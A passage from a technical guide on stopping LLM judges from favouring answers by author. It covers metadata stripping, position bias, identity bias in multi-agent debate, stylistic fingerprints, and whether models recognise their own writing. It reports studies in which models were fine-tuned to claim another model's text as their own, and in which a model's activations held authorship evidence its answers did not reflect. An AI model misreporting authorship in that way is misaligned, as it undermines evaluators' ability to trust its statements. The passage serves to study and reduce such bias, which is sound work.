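
### Controls

The order of A's and B's answers changed on 34 of the 200 questions, or 17 percent. Marioriyad and colleagues call this share the verdict shift rate. It can include changes that would have happened anyway, so the company should also show the judge the same version twice. If 20 verdicts change between the two runs, about equally in each direction, much of the 17 percent is noise. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Two samples from an unchanged model should show no difference beyond noise.

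Kaplan also tested the method on models that had received known amounts of harmful training, to see how small a change it could detect. The company could check its own test in a similar way by planting a note beside one answer claiming that an expert had approved it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that such claims strongly influence judges, especially when attributed to a domain expert, so a test that misses the note would probably miss a file name too. *Grounded but Not Immune* also used a placebo, a neutral note of the same length. A company that compares prompts with and without file names needs a placebo too, because adding any text might affect the judge.

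### Repeated calls and the smallest detectable effect

The company could also have made 200 comparisons by testing 10 questions 20 times each, but that would have been a much weaker test. If A's and B's answers to one question are almost equally good, a file name may decide the verdict nearly every time. All 20 comparisons would then concern the same close decision and show little about how the judge treats other questions.

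The design effect is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of an average. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 in an experiment that repeated each code-editing task 13 times. The 13 repeats therefore provided as much information as between one and about five independent tasks.

The remedy is to average the repeats for each question and treat the question as the unit of analysis. Related questions may also have to count as one unit. Kaplan asked each question in six paraphrases and analysed the six as a group. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups could make the standard error look a third of its true size.

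Before running a test, the company should work out the smallest effect it could reliably detect. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, Miller's formula comes to

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(variance of the differences ÷ number of questions).

In the file-name example, each question scores +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the verdict changed and in which direction. The variance is 0.17 − 0.09² ≈ 0.162, where 0.17 is the share of verdicts that changed and 0.09 is the average difference. With 200 questions, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √(0.162 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points, just below the made-up effect of 9 points. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 3,200 questions.

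Repeated calls still help when the judge's verdicts are noisy, but the benefit is limited. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one call per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, an unlimited number of calls would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

### Topics, length and format

A classifier can score well without having learned anything about style. Suppose each model answers every question three times, and the company divides the answers at random between training and testing. Model A's three answers about the refund deadline may be almost identical, so a classifier trained on two of them can recognise the third. On a new question it might do no better than chance. The test must therefore use new topics, so all the answers about refunds must be in either the training set or the test set. Dividing by topic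 also helps if model A mostly handles billing questions, because a classifier that has only learned to recognise billing will do badly on other topics.

With secret 2, permitted information can reveal the secret. Customers who have missed payments probably ask more often about late fees, and the judge is allowed to read the question. A classifier might detect most of the missed payments from the questions alone. The company should therefore train one classifier on the questions and another on the questions and answers together. Only the second classifier's improvement over the first counts as a leak through the answers.

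A classifier can also identify a model by the length or format of its answers, for example by counting words if model A writes twice as much as the others. This is a real leak, because the judge can see the length too, but the company may blame the wording and pay for a rewriter that leaves the length unchanged. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes conditional usable information, which measures what a text adds for a reader who already knows some attribute of it, such as its length. If a classifier that sees only the length is right 55 percent of the time, and one that sees the whole text is right 58 percent of the time, making the answers equally long would probably help more than changing their style.

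### When a test finds no difference

Suppose the company had tested the file names on only 50 questions, and the order changed in favour of the answer with A's name on five of them and against it on three. The difference is 4 percentage points and the p-value is about 0.73, but this doesn't show that the names have no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −7 to +15 points, so a test this small could not have ruled out the 9-point effect found in the larger test.

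To support a claim that any leak is too small to matter, the company has to decide in advance how large an effect it can accept, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. One common method requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie inside the acceptable range. Khoeurn and colleagues used it to compare their system with a simpler one, accepting differences from −0.15 to +0.15 on their two-point scale. When the judge was given only the answers, the interval was −0.133 to +0.110, so they could call the systems equally correct. They could not do so when the judge was given the records of the intermediate stages, because the interval ran from −0.057 to +0.177, past the upper limit. If the company accepted an effect of up to 3 points either way, it would need more than 500 questions even if the measured difference were exactly zero.

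Such a result covers only the outcome that the company measured. A file name that doesn't change the order of A's and B's answers might still move C's answer or change the judge's written comments. But testing many outcomes or paths raises the risk of false alarms. With seven independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30 percent unless the company corrects for the number of tests.

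The result also covers only the judge and prompt the company used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that the choice of judge models accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in a safety benchmark's results, and that more test items would not have reduced that share of the error. A company that changes its judge model has to run the swap test again.

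## Removing names, labels and other metadata

In the made-up swap test, file names changed how the judge ranked the answers. The judge doesn't need the file names, so the company can delete them. Much of the information that could reveal who wrote an answer is metadata like this, attached to the answer rather than part of it. Removing it is the easiest fix, so it makes sense to start there.

### What to strip or randomise

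The program that builds the judge's prompt should strip the metadata as its last step. It should store the key linking answers to authors in a place the judge cannot read.

| What to look for | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Names of models and companies | Delete them, including inside the answers | Judges may favour or distrust a name, and some models introduce themselves |
| Markers such as "your earlier answer" | Number the answers instead | Models treat their own answers and other models' answers differently |
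| Claims about the author, such as "expert" | Delete them | Judges defer to status |
| Dates and timestamps | Delete them unless the task depends on them | Judges prefer answers marked as recent, and a time can give away a slow model |
| File names, request numbers, customer identifiers | Replace them with random labels, new for each question | A fixed label connects answers across questions |
| Order of the answers | Shuffle it, or show both orders | Judges respond to position, and the order may depend on the author |
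| Order of criteria and score options | Shuffle it | It can change the score |
| Message roles | Quote every answer in a new conversation | Models are more lenient towards their own earlier messages |
| Layout and length | Use one plain format and enforce a length limit | Both can identify a model, and judges tend to prefer longer answers |

Marioriyad and colleagues also labeled answers with invented sources, in addition to invented dates. Judges tended to prefer experts to other humans, humans to language models, and language models to unknown sources. Judges could notice a label and still be influenced by it. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in about half of their explanations, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, respectively.

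Message roles, which mark each message in a chat prompt as coming from the user or the model, are easy to overlook. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier message than when the user presented it. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a related "blind spot" of 64.5 percent across 14 models, in which models missed an error attributed to themselves but corrected the identical error when it was attributed to the user. A model that reviews its own work should therefore do so in a new conversation.

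Order can matter even when the judge scores only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that picked a score from a list and found that a score's position in the list affected how often the judges picked it. The order of the criteria also had an effect.

Length is the hardest item in the table to fix, because models often miss a target word count. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74 percent of the decided comparisons. They then set a target of a tenth of the article's length, but only 7 percent of one model's first drafts came within 10 percent of the target. They fixed this with a program that counted the words and sent back drafts outside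 that range, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57 percent.

### Hiding authorship in a debate

In a debate, a model reads its own earlier answer next to a peer's. *When Identity Skews Debate* treats what follows as an update of beliefs. The model starts with some amount of belief in each possible answer, b. After reading the two answers, it adds a weight w_self to its own answer and w_peer to its peer's. It then picks an answer with a probability proportional to its belief. If the two answers differ,

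chance of adopting the peer's answer = (b_peer + w_peer) ÷ T,

chance of keeping its own = (b_own + w_self) ÷ T,

where T is the total belief after the update. The paper calls these chances conformity and obstinacy.

Suppose a model starts with 5 units of belief in its own answer and 3 in its peer's. With labels, it adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 4 to the peer's, so it switches with probability 7/13, or 54 percent, even though it initially believed its own answer more. If the labels are removed and it adds a weight of 2.5 to each answer, the probability of switching falls to 5.5/13, or 42 percent.

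The paper measures identity bias by taking conformity minus obstinacy with the labels and subtracting the same difference without them. In the model, this equals (w_peer − w_self) ÷ T, which is 3/13 or about 0.23 in the example. A positive value means a model defers to peers because they are peers, and a negative value means it favours its own answer because the answer is its own.

The experiments covered five open-weight models (two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B) on graduate-level science, medicine, sentence completion and school mathematics. In each debate, five copies of one model answered, and each copy read one peer's answer. The bias was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was largest for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on medicine, where the model adopted the peer's answer in 80.0 percent of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2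 percent. With the labels removed, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 percent, close to the even split one would expect between copies of the same model.

On medicine, however, Llama's difference went from +0.151 to −0.157, so anonymous Llama agents kept to their own answers about as much as labelled ones had deferred. The anonymous prompt also shuffled the answers, while the standard prompt always put the model's own answer first, so some of the measured bias may be an effect of order.

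Hiding the agents' identities left accuracy largely unchanged. The paper argues that this is expected because removing a label adds no evidence about which answer is right. Anonymity did change which answers the agents gave up. With the larger Qwen model on medical questions, agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3 percent less often, and they corrected a wrong answer after reading a right one 14.9 percent less often. The bias from labels grew in the second round of debate, so a designer should remove them in every round.

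Removing identities can discard useful information, for instance when one participant is an expert. When the researchers gave one agent the role of a doctor, anonymity reduced conformity to its answers by a third, the same proportion as for a general assistant. But the doctor was the same model with a different prompt and was no more accurate, so the test doesn't show what a debate loses through anonymity when one participant knows more than the others.

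### Labels without style

A judge that favours its own essays may be responding to the label, the style or the quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) removed style as a cue by giving the judges no prose from the competing models. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a character. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria.

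With no labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than the others' selections. Favouritism explained little of this. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for each selector's quality and each judge's severity, leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.06).

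That result is an average over judges. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, they again found no significant self-preference overall, but the judges varied a lot. The average therefore doesn't show that any particular judge is free of self-preference.

For the label test, they paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, one its own and one another model's. The judge then scored each selection under a true label and under a false one. These were the average scores:

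| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the true author made almost no difference. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

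In a smaller test on research proposals, labels also affected scores, though not always in the same direction. A label claiming that the judge had written a proposal raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Khullar and colleagues, who found little effect from stating authorship, and Ansari and colleagues, whose judges barely responded to printed names. The task may explain the difference, because selecting a story has no right answer and so may leave more room for a label to influence the score. Either way, a company can remove a label that the judge doesn't need without losing anything.

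### Biases that cancel

An author's identity may reach the judge through several channels, and hiding it in only one can make the scores less fair. Suppose the judge scores answers out of ten, and model A's answer deserves 7.0. The file name `model-a.txt` raises the score by 0.6 because the judge is biased toward model A. A line in the case notes lowers it by 0.5 because it names A as the model that handled the customer's last complaint. The answer gets 7.1 with both clues present, but 6.5 if only the file name is removed.

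| File name | Case note | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | 7.1 |
| Hidden | Shown | 6.5 |
| Shown | Hidden | 7.6 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 7.0 |

If the company hides only the file name, the score goes from 0.1 too high to 0.5 too low. If it compares only the first and last rows, it sees a change of 0.1 and may conclude that the judge's scores don't depend on who wrote the answer. It has to test all four versions to find both biases and to check whether one depends on the other.

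*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) reports biases that cancel each other out in TRUST, a pipeline that scores political statements. A fact-checking model sends its findings to three other models, called advocates, which score the statement. If the advocates disagree, they read one another's scores and reasons and may revise their own. The pipeline includes model names with both the fact-checker's findings and the advocates' reasons.

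Dietrich measured how far the advocates moved towards their peers' average, on scales from −2 to +2. Hiding the names only in the second round changed this movement by at most 0.018 points. Hiding them in both places reduced it by 0.030 to 0.087 points when all three advocates were the same model, and increased it by 0.031 when they were different models. Dietrich concludes that the two sets of names had opposite effects that cancelled out, and that hiding only one set would wrongly suggest there was no bias.

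The figures better fit a simpler explanation, that the second-round names had little effect. If the effects are additive, hiding only those names measures their effect alone. The change was close to zero, so there was little to cancel. Two large opposite effects would have produced the reverse pattern, with a clear change from hiding one set of names and almost none from hiding both.

None of the differences in the experiment was statistically significant, and two runs of the same Gemini version, with every name visible, differed by 0.062 points, more than most of the reported effects. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for cancellation, but the arithmetic in the example is enough reason to hide names everywhere and test each place separately.

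### Order

Judges respond to an answer's position, even though position has nothing to do with quality. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, judges that had to choose a winner gave inconsistent verdicts on 24 to 53 percent of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed, depending on the judge and the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates of 25 to 76 percent in three smaller judges.

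The position a judge prefers may depend on the order of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues' judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article. This was the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. A company that rearranges its prompt could therefore reverse the bias without noticing.

The strength of the bias also varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a test in which judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38.

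The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and either average the two verdicts or count a win only if the same answer wins twice. In the running example, four answers make six pairs, so this takes twelve calls per question. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreements between orders by 44 to 65 percent by letting the judge declare a tie and asking it to reflect before choosing.

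Averaging a judge's choices over both orders removes the advantage of position, but it makes the judge look less able to tell good answers from bad ones. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90 percent of the time, and a judge with no position bias would choose A's answer over B's 73 percent of the time. In the paper's model, the biased judge chooses A's answer about 96 percent of the time when it comes first and 23 percent when it comes second. The average is 60 percent instead of 73, so A's lead looks much smaller than it should.

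When two answers are nearly equal in quality, position bias multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by about 1 − D², where D is the chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the chance of picking the second. Here the judge picks the first 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, so D is 0.8 and only about 36 percent of the sensitivity remains. A company that combined several judges and dropped the least sensitive might drop one that only seemed insensitive because of its position bias.

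To correct for position bias, Liu and colleagues record which answer came first and estimate the position effect along with answer quality. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, this moved GPT-4 above Claude v1 into first place, in agreement with human votes. But the correction can't recover a preference that doesn't appear in the judge's choices. One judge chose the first answer in more than 99 percent of judgments on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the correction.

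### What remains in the text

Showing the answers in both orders doesn't affect a preference for features of the answers themselves, such as length or a familiar style. Similarly, removing metadata doesn't protect the customer's record once an answer mentions the missed payments.

A model may also remain recognisable after its name is removed. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance, even though the models wrote no prose. Prose contains many more clues. Dietrich's *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.2, which kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated" in its analyses of political statements. Dietrich suggests paraphrasing the answers before another model reads them, but warns that this may change their meaning.

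## Recognising which model wrote a text

Once the metadata is removed, only the text of the answers can reveal which model wrote them. A trained classifier can identify the model from that text. The judge in the running example has not been trained to do this, but a model may recognise its own writing without such training, an ability called self-recognition.

### What a stylistic fingerprint consists of

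In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new answers, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. To find out which features of the text made this possible, they removed or scrambled parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on the altered text.

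| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Layout only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

Models can be identified mostly by how often they use particular words. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on", and used common words such as "the" and "and" less than the other models did. The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50 percent accuracy.

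Plain formatting and a length limit, which the company needs anyway, do little to hide which model wrote a text. In a test with four smaller open-weight models, an instruction to write plain text lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3 to 91.4 percent, and a limit of 100 words lowered it to 93.0 percent. Changing a model's sampling settings, such as its temperature, probably wouldn't hide it either, because the classifier could barely tell apart one model's answers under different settings. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance.

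Models can also be identified by the code they write. Dietrich cites an experiment by Bisztray and colleagues in which a classifier identified, with 95.4 percent accuracy, which of five models had written a program.

### Classifiers that name the author

A judge in a pipeline usually reads texts written under strict instructions, which might leave less room for a model's own style. Dietrich had conjectured that short texts written to a fixed role would contain little information about which model wrote them. He tested this on 55 political statements, such as the claim that a minimum wage of $20 an hour would reduce poverty without significant job losses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed every statement five times, with the same prompt and with names removed. Texts by Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B made up a fifth class, "unknown". Dietrich trained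 T5-base, a small language model with 220 million parameters, to predict each text's class.

The results are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of texts given the class's label that belong to it) with recall (the share of the class's texts that get the right label). Dietrich split the statements into five groups, trained T5 on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating through the groups. The average F1 was 0.991, compared with 0.996 when texts about the same statement could appear in both training and testing. The gap is so small that T5 must have learned mainly style, not topics. On another 24 statements that Dietrich had set aside, T5 scored 0.978.

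T5 scored 0.977 with about 440 training texts, compared with 0.866 with about 220. A company could collect 440 labelled answers in a day.

Dietrich also gave the task to language models without training them. These models chose among the four named authors, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, not 20 percent as the paper states. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 70.4 percent of 900 texts correctly. With 40 labelled examples in its prompt, it identified 99.6 percent, and Dietrich used those answers as the training labels for T5. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B scored about 24 percent on a sample of about 200 texts, no better than guessing. With examples it reached 39 or 47 percent (the paper gives both figures), and it seldom recognised GPT or Gemini.

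The jump from 70.4 to 99.6 percent matters for how the company writes its prompts. Many judge prompts include worked examples of good and bad answers. If these examples are labelled with the names of the models that wrote them, the judge may learn to recognise which model wrote a new answer.

### Where the classifiers fail

Dietrich's figures come from one domain, one prompt and one temperature setting. The "unknown" class in the test consisted of texts by Qwen and Llama, and T5 had trained on texts by both, although Dietrich describes them as models it had not seen. T5 therefore learned "unknown" as a fifth style, and its score doesn't show how it would classify a text by an unfamiliar model.

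A classifier may confidently name the wrong model when a text comes from a model it was not trained on. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) describes a system built for Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-text detection. The system names Claude, Gemini, Llama or OpenAI as the source only when three different classifiers agree. They failed to agree on only about 1 percent of 200,000 texts from those four families. They also rightly failed to agree on nearly every text by phi-4 and Grok-1, which were not in the training data. But all three attributed 74.2 percent of the texts by DeepSeek-R1, which was also absent from the training data, to OpenAI.

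In the running example, the company knows that one of its four models wrote each answer, so unfamiliar models are a problem only when a substitute is used. Model updates are a more common problem. Ko, Lee and colleagues (*Who's Behind the Text?*, 2026) collected texts from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained classifiers on the oldest version of each and tested them on new kinds of text, newer versions, or both. Their own method trains a separate variant of a language model on each family's texts, then picks the family whose variant gives the text the highest probability, while limiting the influence of any single token.

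| Test texts | Best earlier method | Ko and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of text, same versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text, same versions | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Familiar kinds of text, newer versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New kinds of text, newer versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Random guessing would score 20 percent, so even in the hardest case much of the fingerprint carries over from one version to the next. But a company that tests its classifier months after training it may see its accuracy drop and wrongly conclude that its models can no longer be recognised. It has to retrain the classifier whenever a provider updates a model.

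Ko and colleagues also ran their method on models from other developers, with only GPT, Claude and Gemini as options. It assigned 93.8 percent of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85.2 percent of those by Kimi K2.6 to Claude, and 90.6 percent of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. A model can resemble another because it trained on the other's outputs, and the method identified the teacher of all six models whose teachers were known. These results don't prove that Kimi or MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs, but they do mean that an answer may resemble a judge's own writing even when the models that wrote and judged it come from different developers.

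### Do models recognise their own writing?

In the test without examples, Claude named itself as the author of 79.1 percent of its own texts, which Dietrich treats as tentative evidence of self-recognition. However, Claude correctly identified 96.9 percent of Gemini's texts, so some styles may be easier to recognise regardless of which model is reading.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three 2024 studies of self-recognition, which reached conflicting results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to tell their own outputs from those of other models and people, and that fine-tuning could make them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because the models chose whichever answer they thought best. Laine and colleagues found mixed results, with some models performing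 clearly above chance.

A year later, *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported more pessimistic results from testing ten models on single texts. When asked whether they had written a text, most models scored below 90 percent, which a model could reach by always answering no because there were ten possible authors. Most models answered no nearly every time. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they did about as well as chance.

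St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, argue that these studies disagreed because they set different tasks. Laine and colleagues showed models a pair of texts, one of them by a human. Davidson and colleagues used answers by other models, sometimes more than two at a time, and Bai and colleagues showed one text at a time. To compare these task designs directly, St. Amand and colleagues had up to 21 models respond to 250 prompts in four domains: summaries of how-to articles, general conversation, sensitive questions and code. The same models then tried to recognise their own responses. In some tests they saw a pair and knew that one was theirs, and in others they saw a single text with an even chance of being theirs. The text appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation.

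The format made a large difference. Models generally did better with pairs than with single texts, perhaps because a second text gives them something to compare the style with. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with pairs but eighth with single texts. Claude Opus 4.1 was right about 80 percent of the time or more with pairs in every domain. In several domains, Llama 3.1 8B scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing because it consistently claimed the other model's text as its own.

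### Claiming the better text

Davidson and colleagues' explanation fits this pattern. A model that assumes the better of two texts is its own will seem good at self-recognition when the other text comes from a weaker model, and worse than chance when it comes from a stronger one.

St. Amand and colleagues checked this with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For pairs in the user's message, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points its rating was above the other author's. On the fitted line, an average model is right 60 percent of the time against an equal, 75 percent against a model rated 100 points lower and 45 percent against one rated 100 points higher. Across the four formats, the rating gap accounted for 23 to 34 percent of the variation in accuracy. Stronger models being better at the task can't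 fully explain the pattern, because the analysis compared each model's results against different rivals.

In a second check, the models saw the same material but judged which text was better. With pairs, the rate at which models preferred their own text accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the variation in how well they recognised it, depending on the domain. With single texts, the range was 4 to 75 percent. Causation could run in either direction, since a model might prefer a text because it recognises it. The Arena ratings are better evidence for the quality explanation because they come from human voters, who have no stake in any model's style.

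Quality doesn't explain everything. The fitted lines also give an estimate of how often each model would recognise its own text against a rival with the same rating:

| How the text appeared | Average accuracy against an equal | Models above 50% | Models clearly above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, in the user's message | 59.9% | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| Single text, in the user's message | 54.0% | 19 of 23 | 19 |
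| Pair, as the model's earlier turns | 59.8% | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| Single text, as the model's earlier turn | 51.6% | 8 of 12 | 8 |

"Clearly" means that the 95 percent confidence interval lies above 50 percent. A model with reasoning switched on counts as separate from the same model without it. The averages combine models with very different results. With pairs in the user's message, the estimate was 78 percent for Qwen 3.0 80B without reasoning, 75 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

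These estimates may still partly reflect differences in quality, because two models with the same overall rating can differ on a particular task. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or correctness either, and they cite earlier work in which Llama 3 8B was worse at recognising its own texts when all the texts were the same length. When they kept only comparisons between models within 20 rating points of each other, some models stayed above chance, but too few comparisons remained for a firm conclusion, and many of those were between models from the same developer.

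A judge's answer about which model wrote a text is therefore hard to interpret. If the company in the running example asks its judge which of two answers the judge wrote, the company should also ask, in a separate conversation, which answer is better. If the judge picks the same answer both times, it may only be picking the better answer rather than recognising its own. Pairs in which the judge's own answer is clearly worse are more informative.

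When a model denies writing a text, its internal state may still contain evidence about authorship that its answer doesn't reflect. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a simple classifier that read a model's internal activations could separate the model's news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. It is probably harder for a model to distinguish its own writing from another model's than from a person's.

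### Learning to recognise a style

A model that lacks self-recognition can acquire it through fine-tuning. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on correct answers to the recognition question, using one format or domain at a time, and then tested them on the others. Qwen 3.0 30B improved by an average of 50 percentage points on pairs shown as its own earlier turns and by 20 points on single texts in the user's message. GPT-OSS 20B improved by 7 points on the pairs but fell by 5 points on the single texts. Transfer between domains was also uneven: after training on other domains, Qwen gained 33 points on code and lost 28 on the sensitive questions. St. Amand and colleagues conclude that the skill generalises. This is true on average, but much of the gain between formats comes from one model.

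They also trained models to claim text they hadn't written. After Qwen learned to claim GPT-OSS 120B's conversational answers, it also claimed that model's article summaries and answers to sensitive questions. The training evidently taught Qwen to claim a particular style, even though it wasn't Qwen's own.

Ordinary fine-tuning might have a similar effect by accident, for instance if a company trains its judge on past rankings that mostly favoured one model. A recognition test on the old judge would then be weak evidence about the new one. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, two of the three fine-tuned models also tended to rank their own answers higher after training.

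### Rewriting by another model

The rewriter in the running example puts all four answers into one house style, which ought to hide their authors. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested this kind of protection on texts about financial risk by seven models. One classifier, based on word frequencies, identified the right model for 98.7 percent of the original texts, compared with about 14 percent by chance. Its accuracy fell to 53.1 percent after another model paraphrased the texts, and to 29.0 percent when that model rewrote them in the style of company filings. Translating the texts into another language and back lowered accuracy only to 96.7 percent.

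The protection from rewriting nearly disappeared when the classifier was trained on rewritten texts. Armstrong trained another classifier, based on character sequences, in three ways: on original texts only, on originals plus examples of all four kinds of rewriting, and on originals plus examples of every kind except the one being tested.

| Kind of rewriting | Originals only | All kinds added | All kinds but this one |
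|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Style of company filings | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Rewriting intended to hide the source | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The rewriting had changed the fingerprint without removing it. Sun and colleagues found a similar result when GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers of their five models. Classifiers trained on the rewritten answers still identified the original model 91.4 percent of the time after a paraphrase and 91.8 percent after a translation into Chinese. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in content. The models make different points and go into different amounts of detail, and a faithful paraphrase keeps those differences.

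A judge that has never read rewritten answers labelled with their authors' names is probably closer to the first column of the table. The company's own classifier is closer to the second, because it trains on the rewritten answers.

Experiments with human authors also suggest that rewriting makes authorship harder to identify for a model with no special training in the task, and that some rewriters hide it better than others. Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, had models disguise speeches, blog posts and essays, then asked o3-mini to match the disguised texts to their authors. Its accuracy was 52 to 62 percent when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the texts and 60 to 76 percent when Gemini 2.0 did. In a separate test on undisguised texts, its accuracy was 89 percent.

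Much smaller changes can interfere with self-recognition. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing just two words with synonyms significantly reduced it, especially in stronger models. This would probably have little effect on a trained classifier, which can use all the other words. Substituting synonyms is therefore an easy way to make it harder for a judge that relies on a few familiar expressions to recognise its own answers, but it doesn't make them anonymous.

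### What rewriting costs

Dietrich warned that paraphrasing may change an answer's meaning, but neither Dietrich nor Armstrong measured how often it does. Sun and colleagues' results provide some indirect evidence. When they reduced each answer to a one-paragraph summary, the classifier's accuracy fell to 58.1 percent, far lower than after a paraphrase. The summary hid the author better because it discarded more of what the author had written. To go further, a company would need the rewriter to decide which points every answer makes, which would leave the judge little to rank.

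Even a helpful change can distort the ranking. Suppose model C gives the wrong refund deadline and the rewriter corrects it. The judge then credits C for the rewriter's work, and the company may keep paying for a model that gets deadlines wrong. To catch such changes, staff can compare the amounts, dates and conditions in a sample of answers before and after rewriting. The company can also show the rewritten copy only to the judge and send the customer the original. This keeps the rewriter's mistakes from reaching the customer, though they can still distort the ranking.

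The rewriter has recognisable habits of its own. If it edits all four answers to the same extent, those habits appear in all of them and don't help the judge tell them apart. But a rewriter built on model A might leave A's answers almost untouched, because they already match its habits, and rework the other three. The company can check for this by counting how many words the rewriter changes in each model's answers.

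A house style could also make the judge attribute an answer to the wrong model. Armstrong allowed a classifier to name several possible authors, or none, when it was unsure. It named a single author for only 6 percent of the texts after paraphrasing, but for 55 percent after imitation of company filings, and about three-quarters of those names were wrong. A judge that mistakes C's rewritten answer for A's, and favours A, would still produce an unfair ranking, even though secret 1 had not leaked. Using a rewriter from a developer that supplies neither the judge nor any of the four writing models makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since models from different developers can write alike.

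## Judges that favour their own model's answers

For secret 1, the company mostly cares whether the judge's verdict depends on which model wrote the answer. This is hard to establish because a model that writes the best answers should rank its own first. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants, so measuring it requires subtracting the preference that the answers deserve.

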